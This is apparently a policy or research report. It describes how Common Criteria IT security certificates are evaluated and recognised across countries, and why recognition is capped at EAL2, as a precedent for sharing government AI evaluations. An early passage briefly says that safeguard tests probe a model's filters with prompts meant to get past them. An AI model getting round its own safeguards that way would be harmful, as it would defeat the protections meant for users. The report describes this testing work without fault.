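# The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's Assurance Ceiling as a Precedent for Recognising AI Assessments

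## Security certificates, assurance levels and recognition

Several governments now test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. Each government will have to decide whether to accept another's results or repeat the tests. IT security offers a precedent. Since 2000, a group of governments, today from more than thirty countries, has accepted one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The Common Criteria are the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for stating and evaluating the security of IT products. The arrangement is not binding, and its members plan to accept foreign certificates only up to a fixed depth of evaluation.

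The CCRA is the widest arrangement of this sort, but not the oldest. European governments had already agreed to recognise each other's IT security certificates, and the 1999 text of their agreement, SOG-IS (1999), predates the CCRA by a year. The agreement is named after SOG-IS, the European group of senior officials for information security.

### Two kinds of AI test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give substantial help with severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or act dangerously by itself. Testers want to find the upper limit of what the model can do, so they usually work on a version without its protective filters, and they may train it further, refine their prompts or connect it to software tools. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls these tests "maximal capability evaluations" and advises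 testers to assume a realistic adversary, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model withstand attempts to misuse it. The protections stay on, and testers attack mostly through prompts, looking for wording that gets past every filter or that extracts hazardous information in one field, such as biology. Improving a model's filters should therefore improve its safeguard result but leave its dangerous capabilities unchanged.

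Neither test has to end in a certificate. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written during its first year, the British government's AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. It described its results as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. In IT security, by contrast, governments have a settled procedure that ends in a formal document.

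### One firewall, from claim to certificate

In February 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the genugate firewall 11.0, made by the German company genua. A firewall controls traffic between networks, such as a ministry's internal network and the internet. The public report on the certificate, BSI (2026), lists the participants and the dates of the main steps, so this firewall is a convenient example to follow.

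The vendor, genua, first wrote a Security Target, which sets out what its product protects, against which threats, and which part of the product the evaluators should examine. Evaluators test only against that document, so the vendor's choice of what to include matters a great deal. genua included the software on the main gateway: the programs that filter traffic, the hardened network code of the operating system, and supporting functions such as the logging of security events. It excluded the hardware. It also excluded the software of a second machine, a packet filter that stands behind the gateway in the physical version of the product and gives the internal network another layer of protection.

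None of this is improper, but a badly placed boundary can remove most of a certificate's value. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong, draws on Patel's work as an evaluator at an accredited American laboratory. A vendor can declare, for example, that a company directory outside the product will check passwords, and password checking then becomes an assumption that nobody tests. Vendors also move the boundary during the evaluation. Patel found a published Security Target whose revision history records an expansion of the boundary to satisfy the certifiers.

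The vendor then chooses and pays a laboratory, an arrangement that security economists have long criticised, although national authorities must approve the laboratory. For genugate, the laboratory was secuvera, which the BSI has recognised as an evaluation facility. Evaluators begin by installing the product from the vendor's manuals, because the certificate will apply only to the configuration that those manuals produce. They then compare what the product does with what the Security Target claims. Patel's examples of typical discoveries include a vendor that claims twelve combinations of encryption methods when the evaluator counts nine, and a device that accepts a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates.

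In its evaluation of the genugate firewall, secuvera repeated a sample of genua's own tests, analysed source code and tried to break in. It picked the hardware for each penetration test at random and ran none of these tests on the virtual version, reasoning that the software works the same way whatever it runs on.

The laboratory writes up its findings in an evaluation technical report. According to Patel, each test needs a capture of the network traffic and screenshots that match the exact build and configuration, so that a sceptical reviewer could reconstruct what happened. Even this record has gaps. For example, if an evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the capture shows only encrypted traffic and a closed connection, so the reviewer has to trust the evaluator's notes for the reason.

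The reviewer works for the certification body, which oversees a country's evaluation laboratories and issues certificates. In Germany this is the BSI. It monitored the evaluation, checked that secuvera's ratings were comparable with those in other evaluations, and wrote a 26-page certification report. secuvera's technical report is dated 9 February 2026, the evaluation ended on 19 February, and the BSI issued the certificate on 23 February. This was a re-certification of a version from 2021, so secuvera could reuse part of the earlier work. According to Patel, evaluations commonly take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

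By this point the participants know very different amounts about the firewall. genua and secuvera have worked with the source code. The BSI has the technical report, which it lists in its bibliography as a "confidential document". Everyone else gets the Security Target and the certification report. The BSI's public account of the attempts to break in is a few short paragraphs. They cover the general types of attacker that secuvera considered, the sampling of hardware, and the verdict that no attack scenario with high attack potential succeeded, provided that the operator takes all the measures that genua requires. They do not reveal which attacks secuvera tried or how close any of them came to succeeding. The BSI also prints checksums of the source code archives. Someone who already holds the code could use these to confirm that it is the version secuvera examined, but they reveal nothing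 about the code itself.

A foreign government normally starts from the same public documents as any other buyer. It can read the vendor's claims and the certification body's conclusions, but it depends on the certification body for the evidence connecting them.

How much is published varies somewhat. The full Security Target for TactiGuard PG, a Saab product that Germany certified in 2026, is confidential, and sec-certs' *TactiGuard PG* (2026), an entry in a public database of certificates, lists a separate "Lite" version. By contrast, jtsec's *Evaluation Technical Report* (2026), a 68-page report by a Spanish laboratory on the OPNsense firewall, is available on the OPNsense website. However, that evaluation took place under LINCE, a national Spanish scheme separate from the Common Criteria, and lasted about five weeks.

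According to Patel, a certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national body reviewed the work. The certificate does not cover the next software version or any features the vendor left out of the evaluation. The genugate certificate runs until 22 February 2031, but because attack methods improve, the BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, where users need current results. The BSI can also revoke the certificate if someone finds an exploitable vulnerability.

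Certified products do fail. Researchers found ROCA, a weakness in how certain chips generated encryption keys, in products certified at high assurance levels. Other researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. Patel uses such cases to show that a product in use can fall short of its certificate, but makes no claim about how often this happens. The cases also do not show that evaluation is worthless, since nobody knows how many flaws the laboratories caught before the products went on sale.

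### What an Evaluation Assurance Level measures

genua's certificate carries the label "EAL 4 augmented". An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is one of seven standard packages of evaluation work. Each package consists of assurance components, which are individual demands on the developer and the evaluator, such as a design description of a certain detail or an independent test of a certain thoroughness. Common Criteria (2022), the part of the standard that defines the packages, presents them as a scale that balances the assurance a buyer obtains against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. Assurance here means justified confidence that the product meets its stated security claims.

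The AVA_VAN family of components covers the search for vulnerabilities. It has five grades, and the higher ones require resistance to stronger attackers. The standard rates an attacker by "attack potential", which combines factors such as expertise, time and equipment.

| Level | Official name | Main evidence added | AVA_VAN grade and attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic description of functions, user manuals, the laboratory's own tests | 1: search of public sources |
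| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Full Security Target, basic design, the developer's test results | 2: basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More detailed design, wider test coverage, controls on the development site | 2: basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete description of interfaces, modular design, source code | 3: enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally verified designed and tested | Design in semi-formal notation, well-structured code | 4: moderate |
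| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy, complete mapping of the source code | 5: high |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal presentation of the high-level design, repetition of all the developer's tests | 5: high |

The laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. At EAL2 the developer only has to supply design information and test results that good commercial practice would produce anyway. Evaluators first examine source code at EAL4. This is probably the largest single change for them on the scale, because at lower levels they know the inside of the product only from descriptions. EAL7 evaluation is so demanding that it is practical only for products with a tightly focused security function.

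Two steps on the scale add evidence without requiring the product to resist a stronger attacker. EAL3, like EAL2, requires resistance to an attacker with basic attack potential, and EAL7, like EAL6, to one with high attack potential. The extra evidence gives the buyer better grounds for believing the product's security claims.

An EAL measures how closely evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. A well-built product may have had only a light examination, while a mediocre one may have had a thorough examination of modest claims. Nor does an EAL show how sensitive the information the product protects is. The standard advises that the expense of EAL6 or EAL7 is justified where the assets are valuable and the risks high, but developers and buyers also weigh other factors when choosing a level.

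Fortinet's *FortiOS® 7.2 Security Target* (2026) sets out the security claims for the operating system of a widely sold line of firewalls. The level on its cover is EAL4+, which means EAL4 with some additions. These firewalls are ordinary commercial products that an office can buy for everyday use. EAL4 is attractive to companies like Fortinet because, according to the standard, it is the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line.

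Now suppose that a defence ministry runs an old gateway between a secret network and an open one. The company that built it has lost much of the development record and cannot supply the source code. A leak through the gateway would do far more damage than a break-in at the office, yet the ministry may be unable to get an evaluation above EAL2, the level the standard suggests for legacy systems and for cases where access to the developer is limited. This constraint would apply however much the ministry cared about secrecy.

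The number can also mislead because a vendor may add components to a level or replace them with stronger ones, which the standard calls augmentation. The genugate firewall has the ordinary EAL4 package for its design documents and source code, but its vulnerability analysis is at AVA_VAN.5, the grade required at EAL6 and EAL7. A buyer who compared only the EAL numbers would rank it below an unaugmented EAL5 product, for which the evaluators had to consider only attackers with moderate attack potential.

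The American scheme has dropped EALs, as Patel explains, and evaluates every product in a category against the same Protection Profile, a standard set of security requirements for that type of product. Each product must match the profile exactly, with no requirements added or left out. The levels remain in the international standard. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the part with the standard packages in April 2026, and ISS's *ISO/IEC 15408-1*, the Serbian standards institute's entry for the new edition of the introductory part, still refers to the EALs.

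### Recognition and its neighbours

Recognising a foreign certificate means giving it the same weight as one's own, without repeating the evaluation. Under the European agreement of 1999, states were to recognise a certificate if the evaluators and certifiers had worked in a "duly professional manner" and had used agreed, publicly available criteria and methods. These conditions concerned how the evaluation was done. A government that recognises certificates judges how the other country's laboratories and certification body work, then accepts their verdicts on individual products, most of which it will never examine.

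A security certificate does not guarantee the certified product. The BSI states on its certificate for the genugate firewall that neither it nor any organisation that recognises the certificate endorses the firewall or gives a warranty for it.

Governments can also cooperate on testing by harmonising their rules, so that everyone works from the same requirements while each country still does its own testing. The Common Criteria is an example. Government bodies from twelve countries, including Germany and the United States, contributed to the 2022 edition. Practice in those two countries still differs, since the American scheme requires a Protection Profile and Germany's BSI certified genugate without one. A shared standard makes results easier to compare, but it does not commit one government to accepting another's results.

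Governments can also share test data and let the recipient draw its own conclusions. Anyone can use the OPNsense report this way. A foreign agency could read the laboratory's account, agree with the observations and still reject the verdict. Under recognition, governments disclose much less to each other and have to trust each other much more.

In joint testing, two governments plan or run the tests together, so each can rely on its own staff's first-hand knowledge and has little need to accept the other's verdict. The British institute signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, and the two had begun joint testing of AI models by the end of the British institute's first year.

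Voluntary reliance is the loosest of these relations. A government uses a foreign result because it finds it convincing, not because it has promised to, and it can decide differently next time. The genugate firewall shows where recognition ends and voluntary reliance begins. According to the BSI, the European agreement covers this certificate for components up to EAL4, while the CCRA covers it only up to EAL2, plus the vendor's procedures for repairing flaws. Canada belongs to the CCRA but not to the European agreement, so a Canadian agency that trusts secuvera's analysis of the source code does so by choice. The same is true if it relies on the vulnerability analysis above AVA_VAN.2, the level recognised in Canada. That analysis counts as AVA_VAN.5 in Germany and as AVA_VAN.3 among the European signatories.

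## How far the Common Criteria arrangement requires recognition

Canada recognises the genugate certificate only up to EAL2 because CCRA members lowered their assurance ceiling in 2014. The ceiling is the highest level at which participants plan to recognise foreign certificates. Under the original rules, Canada would have recognised the evaluation up to EAL4, including secuvera's analysis of the source code.

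### The ceiling in 2000 and in 2014

The CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000) set out the original rules and took effect on 23 May 2000. Article 2 covers any assurance component that EAL1 to EAL4 require, and lets participants add other levels or components if they all agree.

The participants seem to have extended recognition at least once, to flaw remediation (ALC_FLR). This family of components covers how a vendor receives reports of security flaws, repairs them and gets the repairs to its customers. No EAL includes it, so the text of May 2000 did not cover it. However, the BSI's short guide to the rules, *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, counts flaw remediation among the components that participants recognised under the old arrangement. Presumably they added it some time before 2014.

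The revised text is dated 2 July 2014 and took effect on 8 September. Article 2 covers two kinds of certificate. The first is based on EAL1 or EAL2, with or without flaw remediation. The second is based on a collaborative Protection Profile (cPP), a set of requirements written by an international group that the CCRA has endorsed, and may include components up to EAL4 and flaw remediation.

| Subject | May 2000 | July 2014 |
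|---|---|---|
| Certificates covered | EAL1 to EAL4 | EAL1, EAL2 and flaw remediation, or a cPP with components up to EAL4 and flaw remediation |
| Certification bodies | Governmental or non-governmental, possibly several per participant | One governmental body per country |
| Admission of new participants and certification bodies | Unanimous consent | Unanimous consent |
| Periodic assessment | At most five years apart, on one product at EAL3 or EAL4 | About every five years, on at least two products |
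| Legal effect (Article 18) | Not binding | Not binding |

The participants gave vendors 36 months to adjust. Certificates issued before 8 September 2014 kept their recognition under the old rules. Evaluations already under way on that date could finish under the old rules until 8 September 2017, and older certificates could be maintained and re-certified under them until then.

Certification bodies still issue certificates at any level, but other participants count those above EAL2 as EAL2. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024), the official list, states this rule for every certificate at EAL3 or above that does not claim a cPP. For example, in 2023 the Dutch scheme certified the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, at EAL7 with additions. Under the CCRA, other participants recognise this certificate only as EAL2.

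The list also seems to include duplicated work. In March 2023 the Dutch scheme certified version 2 of Waterfall's WF-500, another one-way gateway, at EAL4 with three added components, including the strictest vulnerability analysis. Less than eight weeks later the Singaporean scheme certified the same version with the same package. The list does not give the vendor's reason, and Singapore's laboratory may have reused much of the Dutch evidence. But a Dutch EAL4 certificate counts only as EAL2 in Singapore, so a vendor whose Singaporean customers wanted EAL4 would have had a good reason to apply twice.

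### The route through a collaborative Protection Profile

Annex K of the 2014 text governs cPPs and sets the condition for going above EAL2: the different national schemes must be able to reproduce the evaluation work. In other words, a laboratory in one country should be able to repeat what a laboratory in another country did and get the same result. (In the text of 2000, Annex K was something else, the list of approved certification bodies.)

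A cPP begins with an international Technical Community, a working group that needs the endorsement of the CCRA's Management Committee, on which every participant has a seat. Such communities have written cPPs for network devices, firewalls, disk encryption, databases and printers, among other products. The requirements alone would leave each laboratory to decide how to test them, so the community also writes a supporting document with the evaluation activities. The ND iTC's *Evaluation Activities for Network Device cPP* (2023), for example, covers products such as routers and switches. It is a "Mandatory Technical Document", so evaluators have to follow it whenever their evaluation falls within its scope. If a Canadian and a Korean laboratory both follow it, they should run much the same tests on the same router, and Korea can accept the Canadian result while relying less on the judgement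 of individual Canadian evaluators.

Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPPs) take a long time to develop. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), the arrangement's public log, the community for dedicated security components published its first draft on threats and assumptions in December 2016 and version 1.0 of its cPP in September 2020. The database cPP took almost as long. The Swedish and German schemes released a statement of essential requirements in October 2016, and the cPP followed in June 2020. Technical Communities then have to keep their profiles up to date. The profile for network devices reached version 2.0 in May 2017 and version 2.1 in September 2018. By December 2023 it had reached a corrected version 3.0, which immediately replaced the previous edition.

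The cPP route permits components up to EAL4 but does not require them. For example, a 2020 Swedish certificate for an F5 network product, which according to its title followed the firewall cPP, is listed as "EAL1" with one addition in the product list. So a product certified under a cPP can receive a lighter evaluation than one with an ordinary EAL2 certificate. The benefit to participants in such a case is that everyone has tested the same thing in the same way.

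### What participants undertake

The preamble of 2000 aims to let buyers procure or use a certified product "without the need for further evaluation". The commitments that follow are softer: under Article 2 the participants "plan to recognise" each other's certificates, in accordance with their own laws and regulations, and under Article 5 each "should" do so. The glossary defines recognition as an acknowledgement that the foreign evaluation and certification appear to have met the arrangement's conditions, together with an intention to give all such certificates equal weight.

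Under Article 18, the arrangement has no binding effect in national, international or European law. Participants will not try to enforce it in any court, and outsiders, such as a vendor whose certificate a foreign ministry has ignored, gain no rights under it. The arrangement also requires every certificate to carry a disclaimer of endorsement and warranty, which is why the genugate certificate has one.

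The remaining duties mostly concern information. Each issuing participant should include foreign certificates in its own list of certified products, unless it has a reason under the arrangement not to. It should also share its scheme's rules, its certification reports and any change in its laws that might affect recognition. However, a laboratory or certification body may pass on commercial secrets only with the owner's written consent.

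A state may decline any certificate whose recognition would break its own law, and may decline one for any use in which the product would protect classified information. Any participant may leave by writing to the others. If two participants disagree, they are to negotiate first and then go to the Management Committee, which documents its findings. If that fails, a participant may stop recognising the affected certificates if it notifies the committee. The 2000 text provides for no tribunal or penalties and has no article on expulsion.

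Giving certificates equal weight also doesn't determine how much weight they deserve. Suppose a Canadian agency buys only firewalls with an EAL4 evaluation. It can accept a Canadian certificate at that level and refuse a German one under the current arrangement, because Canada has undertaken only to treat the German certificate as EAL2. Under the rules of 2000, the same refusal would have gone against the arrangement, though nobody could have taken the agency to court for it.

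### How a certification body earns recognition

Since there is no enforcement, the arrangement depends almost entirely on whom the participants let in. A country needs the unanimous consent of the existing participants both to join and to become an issuer of recognised certificates. Before an issuer's certificates are recognised, it must also pass a shadow certification, in which foreign experts follow its certification body through a real evaluation.

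The CCRA's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) sets out the current procedure. The applicant agrees to pay the assessment team's costs whether or not its application succeeds, and offers at least two evaluations that are complete or well advanced. The team consists of two or more people, each with at least two years' experience as a certifier. Other members of the arrangement may send observers.

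For about four weeks the team reads the applicant's written procedures for training certifiers, assigning them to projects, approving laboratories, managing conflicts of interest and keeping decisions consistent across laboratories. Then it spends up to two weeks on site. It picks one of the evaluations for close review and turns to the others if that one does not show the whole process. The applicant must show the team every document it used to oversee that evaluation, including the laboratory's technical reports, the certifier's comments on them, meeting minutes and internal records of technical decisions. The team compares these documents, so if the laboratory reported a problem, it can see whether the certifier noticed, what the certifier asked for and whether the answer was good enough.

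However, the team does not redo the laboratory's work. Under the procedure, it should not review the laboratory independently, because the laboratory has its own accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. The team judges only whether the laboratory's reports are good enough for the certification body to supervise it properly. So the team could approve a scheme whose laboratory missed a serious flaw, if the laboratory's reports were thorough and the certifier asked sensible questions about them.

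The team's report goes to the CCRA's Executive Subcommittee, which handles technical matters. The applicant has six months to fix any problems the team found, and the Management Committee votes once the subcommittee is satisfied.

Shadowing has changed along with the ceiling. In 2000 the applicant had to nominate products at EAL3 or EAL4, so the experts watched it work at or just below the highest level that others would recognise. Now it can nominate any evaluation within the scope of the arrangement. If the evaluation does not follow a cPP, its scope need only be broad enough "to allow for a meaningful assessment". A country can therefore become a recognised issuer without showing anyone how it handles source code analysis.

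After admission, other participants check each certification body about every five years in a "voluntary periodic assessment". Under the text of 2000, an assessment cannot begin without the written consent of the government behind the certification body, and that government can withdraw its consent partway through. If the assessors find shortcomings, the body has up to six months to correct them. Between assessments, other governments rely on what a small team concluded from one or two files.

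The rule of one governmental certification body per country has recently come into conflict with European law. The 2000 text allowed private certification bodies, on the grounds that both governmental and private bodies could do trustworthy work. The 2014 revision excluded private bodies, but the European Union has now partly reopened certification to them through its own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which replaces national schemes in EU countries. According to *CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), a procedure from the Swedish certification body CSEC, the national bodies of EU countries may not issue new certificates under their old schemes after 27 February 2026. The BSI issued the genugate certificate four days before that date. CSEC expects private bodies to do the certifying from then on.

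In March 2025, the CCRA's Management Committee agreed a procedure for keeping EU certificates issued by private bodies within the arrangement. A national authority that belongs to the CCRA (CSEC in Sweden) first licenses the private body and its laboratory. It looks at their working methods and technical competence, and asks for the certificate, the certification report and the confidential technical report from a pilot project. The authority then checks every certificate that is to carry the CCRA mark. If it finds a problem, the product keeps its EU certificate but gets no CCRA mark.

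This is more work per certificate than the CCRA requires of a foreign participant, which accepts an approved scheme's certificates without reviewing each one. Private bodies will also take part in the periodic assessments, which will include a review of at least one certificate from each body and possibly interviews and visits. In October 2025, CSEC still expected the CCRA to adapt its shadowing rules because one EU country may have several private certification bodies.

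### A passport chip above the ceiling

A Spanish certificate shows how this applies to one product. In November 2023, MK Smart applied to Spain's certification body, the Centro Criptológico Nacional (CCN), to certify a contactless passport chip, the MK Lotus GovID. The Spanish laboratory Applus finished evaluating it on 19 December 2025. CCN's *Certification Report* (2026) is dated 3 February.

Before the chip releases the holder's data, an inspection terminal must prove that it is entitled to read them, and the chip encrypts the exchange that follows. The evaluation followed a 2009 German Protection Profile for passports of this type. That profile is national and not a cPP, so using it does not qualify the evaluation for recognition above EAL2.

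The chip's evaluation level is EAL4 with seven added components. Six are from EAL5, and the seventh, on the security of the development site, is from EAL6. The chip meets every EAL5 requirement except the one on vulnerability analysis, where it meets the EAL4 requirement, AVA_VAN.3. This means that Applus tested it against attackers with enhanced-basic attack potential.

As the BSI explains, other CCRA participants recognise the results for components above the ceiling at the level of the ceiling, rather than discarding them. For the passport chip, the ceiling is the standard's EAL2 package.

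| What the evaluators examined | Component in the Spanish certificate | What other CCRA participants recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the chip's interfaces | ADV_FSP.5 | ADV_FSP.2 |
| Design | ADV_TDS.4 | ADV_TDS.1 |
| Source code | ADV_IMP.1 | Nothing |
| Internal structure of the code | ADV_INT.2 | Nothing |
| Security of the development site | ALC_DVS.2 | Nothing |
| Development tools | ALC_TAT.2 | Nothing |
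| Coverage of the developer's tests | ATE_COV.2 | ATE_COV.1 |
| Depth of the developer's tests | ATE_DPT.3 | Nothing |
| The laboratory's own tests | ATE_IND.2 | ATE_IND.2 |
| Search for vulnerabilities | AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.2 |

Participants fully recognise the evaluation of the Security Target and the user manuals, because EAL2 and EAL4 have the same requirements for them. Where the table has "Nothing", EAL2 has no component from that family.

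The 2014 arrangement provides the wording "CCRA recognition for components up to EAL 2 and ALC_FLR only" for certificates like this one, and CCN's report ends with wording to the same effect. The chip's certificate does not claim any flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) component, so the mention of it is standard wording. According to the same report, SOG-IS signatories in Europe recognise all the selected components.

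The genugate firewall was evaluated with an ordinary EAL4 package and AVA_VAN.5. The passport chip's evaluation included far more design evidence but assumed weaker attackers. A buyer might have good reasons to prefer one kind of evaluation to the other, but under the CCRA both count as EAL2 with AVA_VAN.2, plus flaw remediation for the firewall.

The CCRA does not prevent a foreign passport office from relying on the rest of the Spanish evaluation, and the certificate is no less valid in Spain. But the office would have to judge the rest itself, and CCN's report gives it little information for doing so. The report covers all the testing in two paragraphs, which name the areas Applus concentrated on, such as access conditions and random number generation, and state that no attack within the tested range succeeded. The full Security Target stays on CCN's premises. CCN promises a public version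 in the report, but the field for its title contains only a note that the manufacturer has yet to send it.

The report is also inconsistent about one of the added components. Its summary lists ALC_CMS.5, which concerns the range of items that the developer keeps under version control. The detailed list of components instead has the lower grade ALC_CMS.4, and gives a neighbouring component, ALC_CMC, a higher grade than EAL4 requires. This is probably a clerical error, and it doesn't affect recognition because other participants count both components at grade 2. A passport office that wanted to rely on the higher grades would have to ask CCN or the manufacturer which version is right.

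The office could also ask the manufacturer for the laboratory's technical report. The participants said in the 2000 preamble that they planned to encourage vendors to share evaluation results with interested parties, but a vendor is free to refuse.

CCN's report also gives an expiry date, 17 January 2031, and a footnote explains that recognition of the certificate ends then. The CCRA introduced a limit in 2019 under which a certificate moves to an archive after five years unless someone formally extends its validity.

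### Who issues certificates and who accepts them

Thirteen countries took part in the arrangement in May 2000. Seven of them issued certificates: Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each had a scheme, and Australia and New Zealand shared one. Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain joined as certificate-consuming participants, which recognise certificates without issuing any.

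The arrangement had 26 participants by September 2014. In January 2026 the Common Criteria website listed 36, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only consume them. Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain have become issuers since 2000, while Finland and Greece are still consumers. Other issuers include India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Turkey. China and Russia do not belong to the arrangement, but their companies can still seek certification because a vendor can apply to any scheme that will accept it. Huawei, for example, has obtained certificates for its databases in Spain and the Netherlands.

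Consuming participants can join more easily because they have no certification body for others to shadow, though they still need everyone's consent. When Cyprus joined in July 2025, its Digital Security Authority said that Cyprus would recognise Common Criteria certificates. Other members do not have to recognise anything from Cyprus in return. Recognition in the CCRA is therefore mutual only among the issuers, and half of the members have accepted one-way recognition.

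Most of the arrangement's recent growth has come from consumers. Jordan and Belgium joined as consumers in late 2024, and Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus followed in 2025. Only Poland and Qatar have become issuers since 2020, both in early 2023. Poland had been a consumer since 2018.

Two founding issuers have become consumers, which still recognise other participants' certificates but no longer issue their own. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, pointed to limited demand from British buyers and developers, and concluded that a national scheme was "no longer an appropriate use of its resources". New Zealand left the scheme it shared with Australia with effect from October 2021, because consumer status better matched the effort it was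 putting in. The British government went from examining products itself to relying on foreign certification bodies, within a ceiling that by then was EAL2 for most products.

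## Why recognition stops at a low assurance level

The CCRA's Management Committee proposed the EAL2 limit two years before the new arrangement took effect. At a meeting in Paris in September 2012, it agreed a vision statement on the arrangement's future. According to the CCRA's summary of the meeting, all nations supported cPPs and agreed that they would help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Two nations, which the CCRA did not name, objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 for products without a cPP. The committee planned more workshops to reach a consensus, and the limit went into the 2014 text.

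The summary gives a reason for adopting cPPs but none for reducing recognition of evaluations without one. Perhaps the participants thought those evaluations were too hard to compare. They may also have doubted the competence of some schemes, worried about secrets, wanted cheaper evaluations, or wanted more control over what their own agencies buy.

The ceiling is older than the CCRA. In October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed an arrangement covering EAL1 to EAL4, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006). We therefore need to explain both why these five close allies wanted a ceiling at all and why a larger group later lowered it.

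### Verdicts that depend on the evaluator

From EAL4 upwards, evaluators read source code, and two competent evaluators may examine different parts of it and reach different verdicts. If that happens often, German and Korean EAL4 certificates for the same firewall may not mean the same thing, and neither government would know. If this explanation is right, participants will recognise evaluations that another scheme could repeat, and will recognise deeper ones only where someone has written down how to repeat them.

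The vision statement fits this well. *The Price to Pay* (2012), an article by atsec, an evaluation company that disliked the statement, quotes its rule that a cPP would normally contain assurance components no higher than EAL2. atsec read the statement as allowing a Technical Community to go up to EAL4 if it could show that different schemes can repeat the evaluation activities. The Arrangement's 2014 text kept that condition.

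A second article, atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), shows how hard agreement was in practice. Its writer, Helmut Kurth, had spent 18 months helping to write a Protection Profile for general-purpose operating systems. The group agreed fairly easily on the basic security functions but found it "hard to impossible" to agree on how to evaluate them. When they discussed whether the evaluator of an open-source product could look at the source code, one scheme's first reaction was that this would destroy the comparability of evaluations. This is only one person's account, and Kurth told the story to criticise that scheme. But anyone can read open-source code, so the scheme's objection can only have been about comparability, not secrecy.

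Kurth also pointed out that the CCRA's development board had set goals in 2008 for a new version of the standard, and that the main difficulties then were subjectivity and the skills evaluators need. In his view, the vision statement dropped these problems without solving them.

The participants responded by writing tests for each type of product. SEALWeb's *Primekey's EJBCA Enterprise CC evaluation*, a consultant's note for a software vendor, describes this approach in an American profile for software that issues digital certificates. The profile has 78 functional requirements, about two thirds of them written specially for this kind of software. Its formal assurance package is only EAL1, but many of the requirements come with detailed instructions. In one test, the evaluator submits requests that break the rules for automatic approval and checks that the software refuses them. SEALWeb argues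 that such tests are more efficient than a generic EAL3 evaluation. The vendor had an interest in that conclusion, but the example shows that a profile can have a low EAL and still require specific tests. The drawback is that an evaluator who follows a script may miss a flaw that the script does not cover.

### Uneven competence in a larger group

Participants may also have trusted some schemes more than others. Membership doubled from 13 countries in 2000 to 26 in 2014, and the promise to recognise each other's certificates may have come to seem less safe. If so, the ceiling should fall as new issuers join, while a smaller group of experienced schemes continues to recognise deeper evaluations.

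The membership figures exaggerate the change, though, because a country that only accepts other countries' certificates cannot issue a bad one. GAO counted 22 participants in February 2006, nine of which issued certificates, up from seven issuers in 2000. The number of issuers grew later. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of the certificates on the official Common Criteria website, covers the numbering systems of 17 national schemes.

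Competence was also a problem in the founding countries. *Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006), written for the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, examined the American scheme, which is run by NIAP, a partnership that the National Security Agency and the US standards institute NIST founded in 1997. It reported that evaluators did not have to demonstrate or maintain their technical competence, that the conflict-of-interest rules for laboratories were weak, and that tight budgets had limited oversight. The US Government Accountability Office found a shortage of the officials who review the laboratories' work. NIAP had lost about ten of them in fiscal year 2005 and needed 12 to 24 months to train a replacement, while the number of products in evaluation had risen from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February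 2006.

Kurth made a similar complaint about the whole arrangement. He wrote that the CCRA had never specified the technical competence that schemes and laboratories need, and had no detailed procedures for checking that their results were comparable.

If participants had mainly been worried about new schemes, they could have made shadow certification stricter, but in 2014 they relaxed it. A lower ceiling applies to everyone, so no government has to tell another that its certifiers are not good enough. That diplomatic advantage might be why the participants chose it, but no one says so in the sources here.

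### Source code, designs and attack methods

In a deep evaluation, the laboratory holds the vendor's source code and design documents, and its notes on failed attacks would help someone plan a better one. Firms and security agencies have good reasons to let only a few people see this material. If secrecy set the ceiling, recognition should stop where evaluators need sensitive evidence, and should stop earliest for the products with the most sensitive designs.

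There is plenty of evidence that secrecy matters. Larsen and colleagues recorded a demand for source code review at every level, and a suggestion that developers at EAL3 and below could avoid revealing proprietary code by submitting the results of automated analysis. GAO reported that nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors made it hard for NIAP to collect even summary figures on the flaws found in evaluations. In the United States at that time, commercial laboratories could not handle evaluations above EAL4 alone, because the NSA had to test the part that went beyond that level. GAO does not give a reason for this rule, but the rule may help explain why the original ceiling was EAL4, since a higher one would have involved an intelligence agency in certificates for export.

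But recognition doesn't require anyone to share this material with a foreign government. Without recognition, a vendor that needs an EAL4 certificate in each of two countries may have to show its code to two laboratories instead of one. So a firm that worries about exposing its code should prefer a high ceiling.

Secrecy probably matters more for its indirect effect. Janovsky and colleagues note that the laboratories' steps, tools and results are often confidential, so outsiders cannot replicate the work later, and that the same laboratory usually does any re-evaluation. If two schemes judge differently, outsiders will not find out until a certified product fails.

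### Cost, delay and the American change of course

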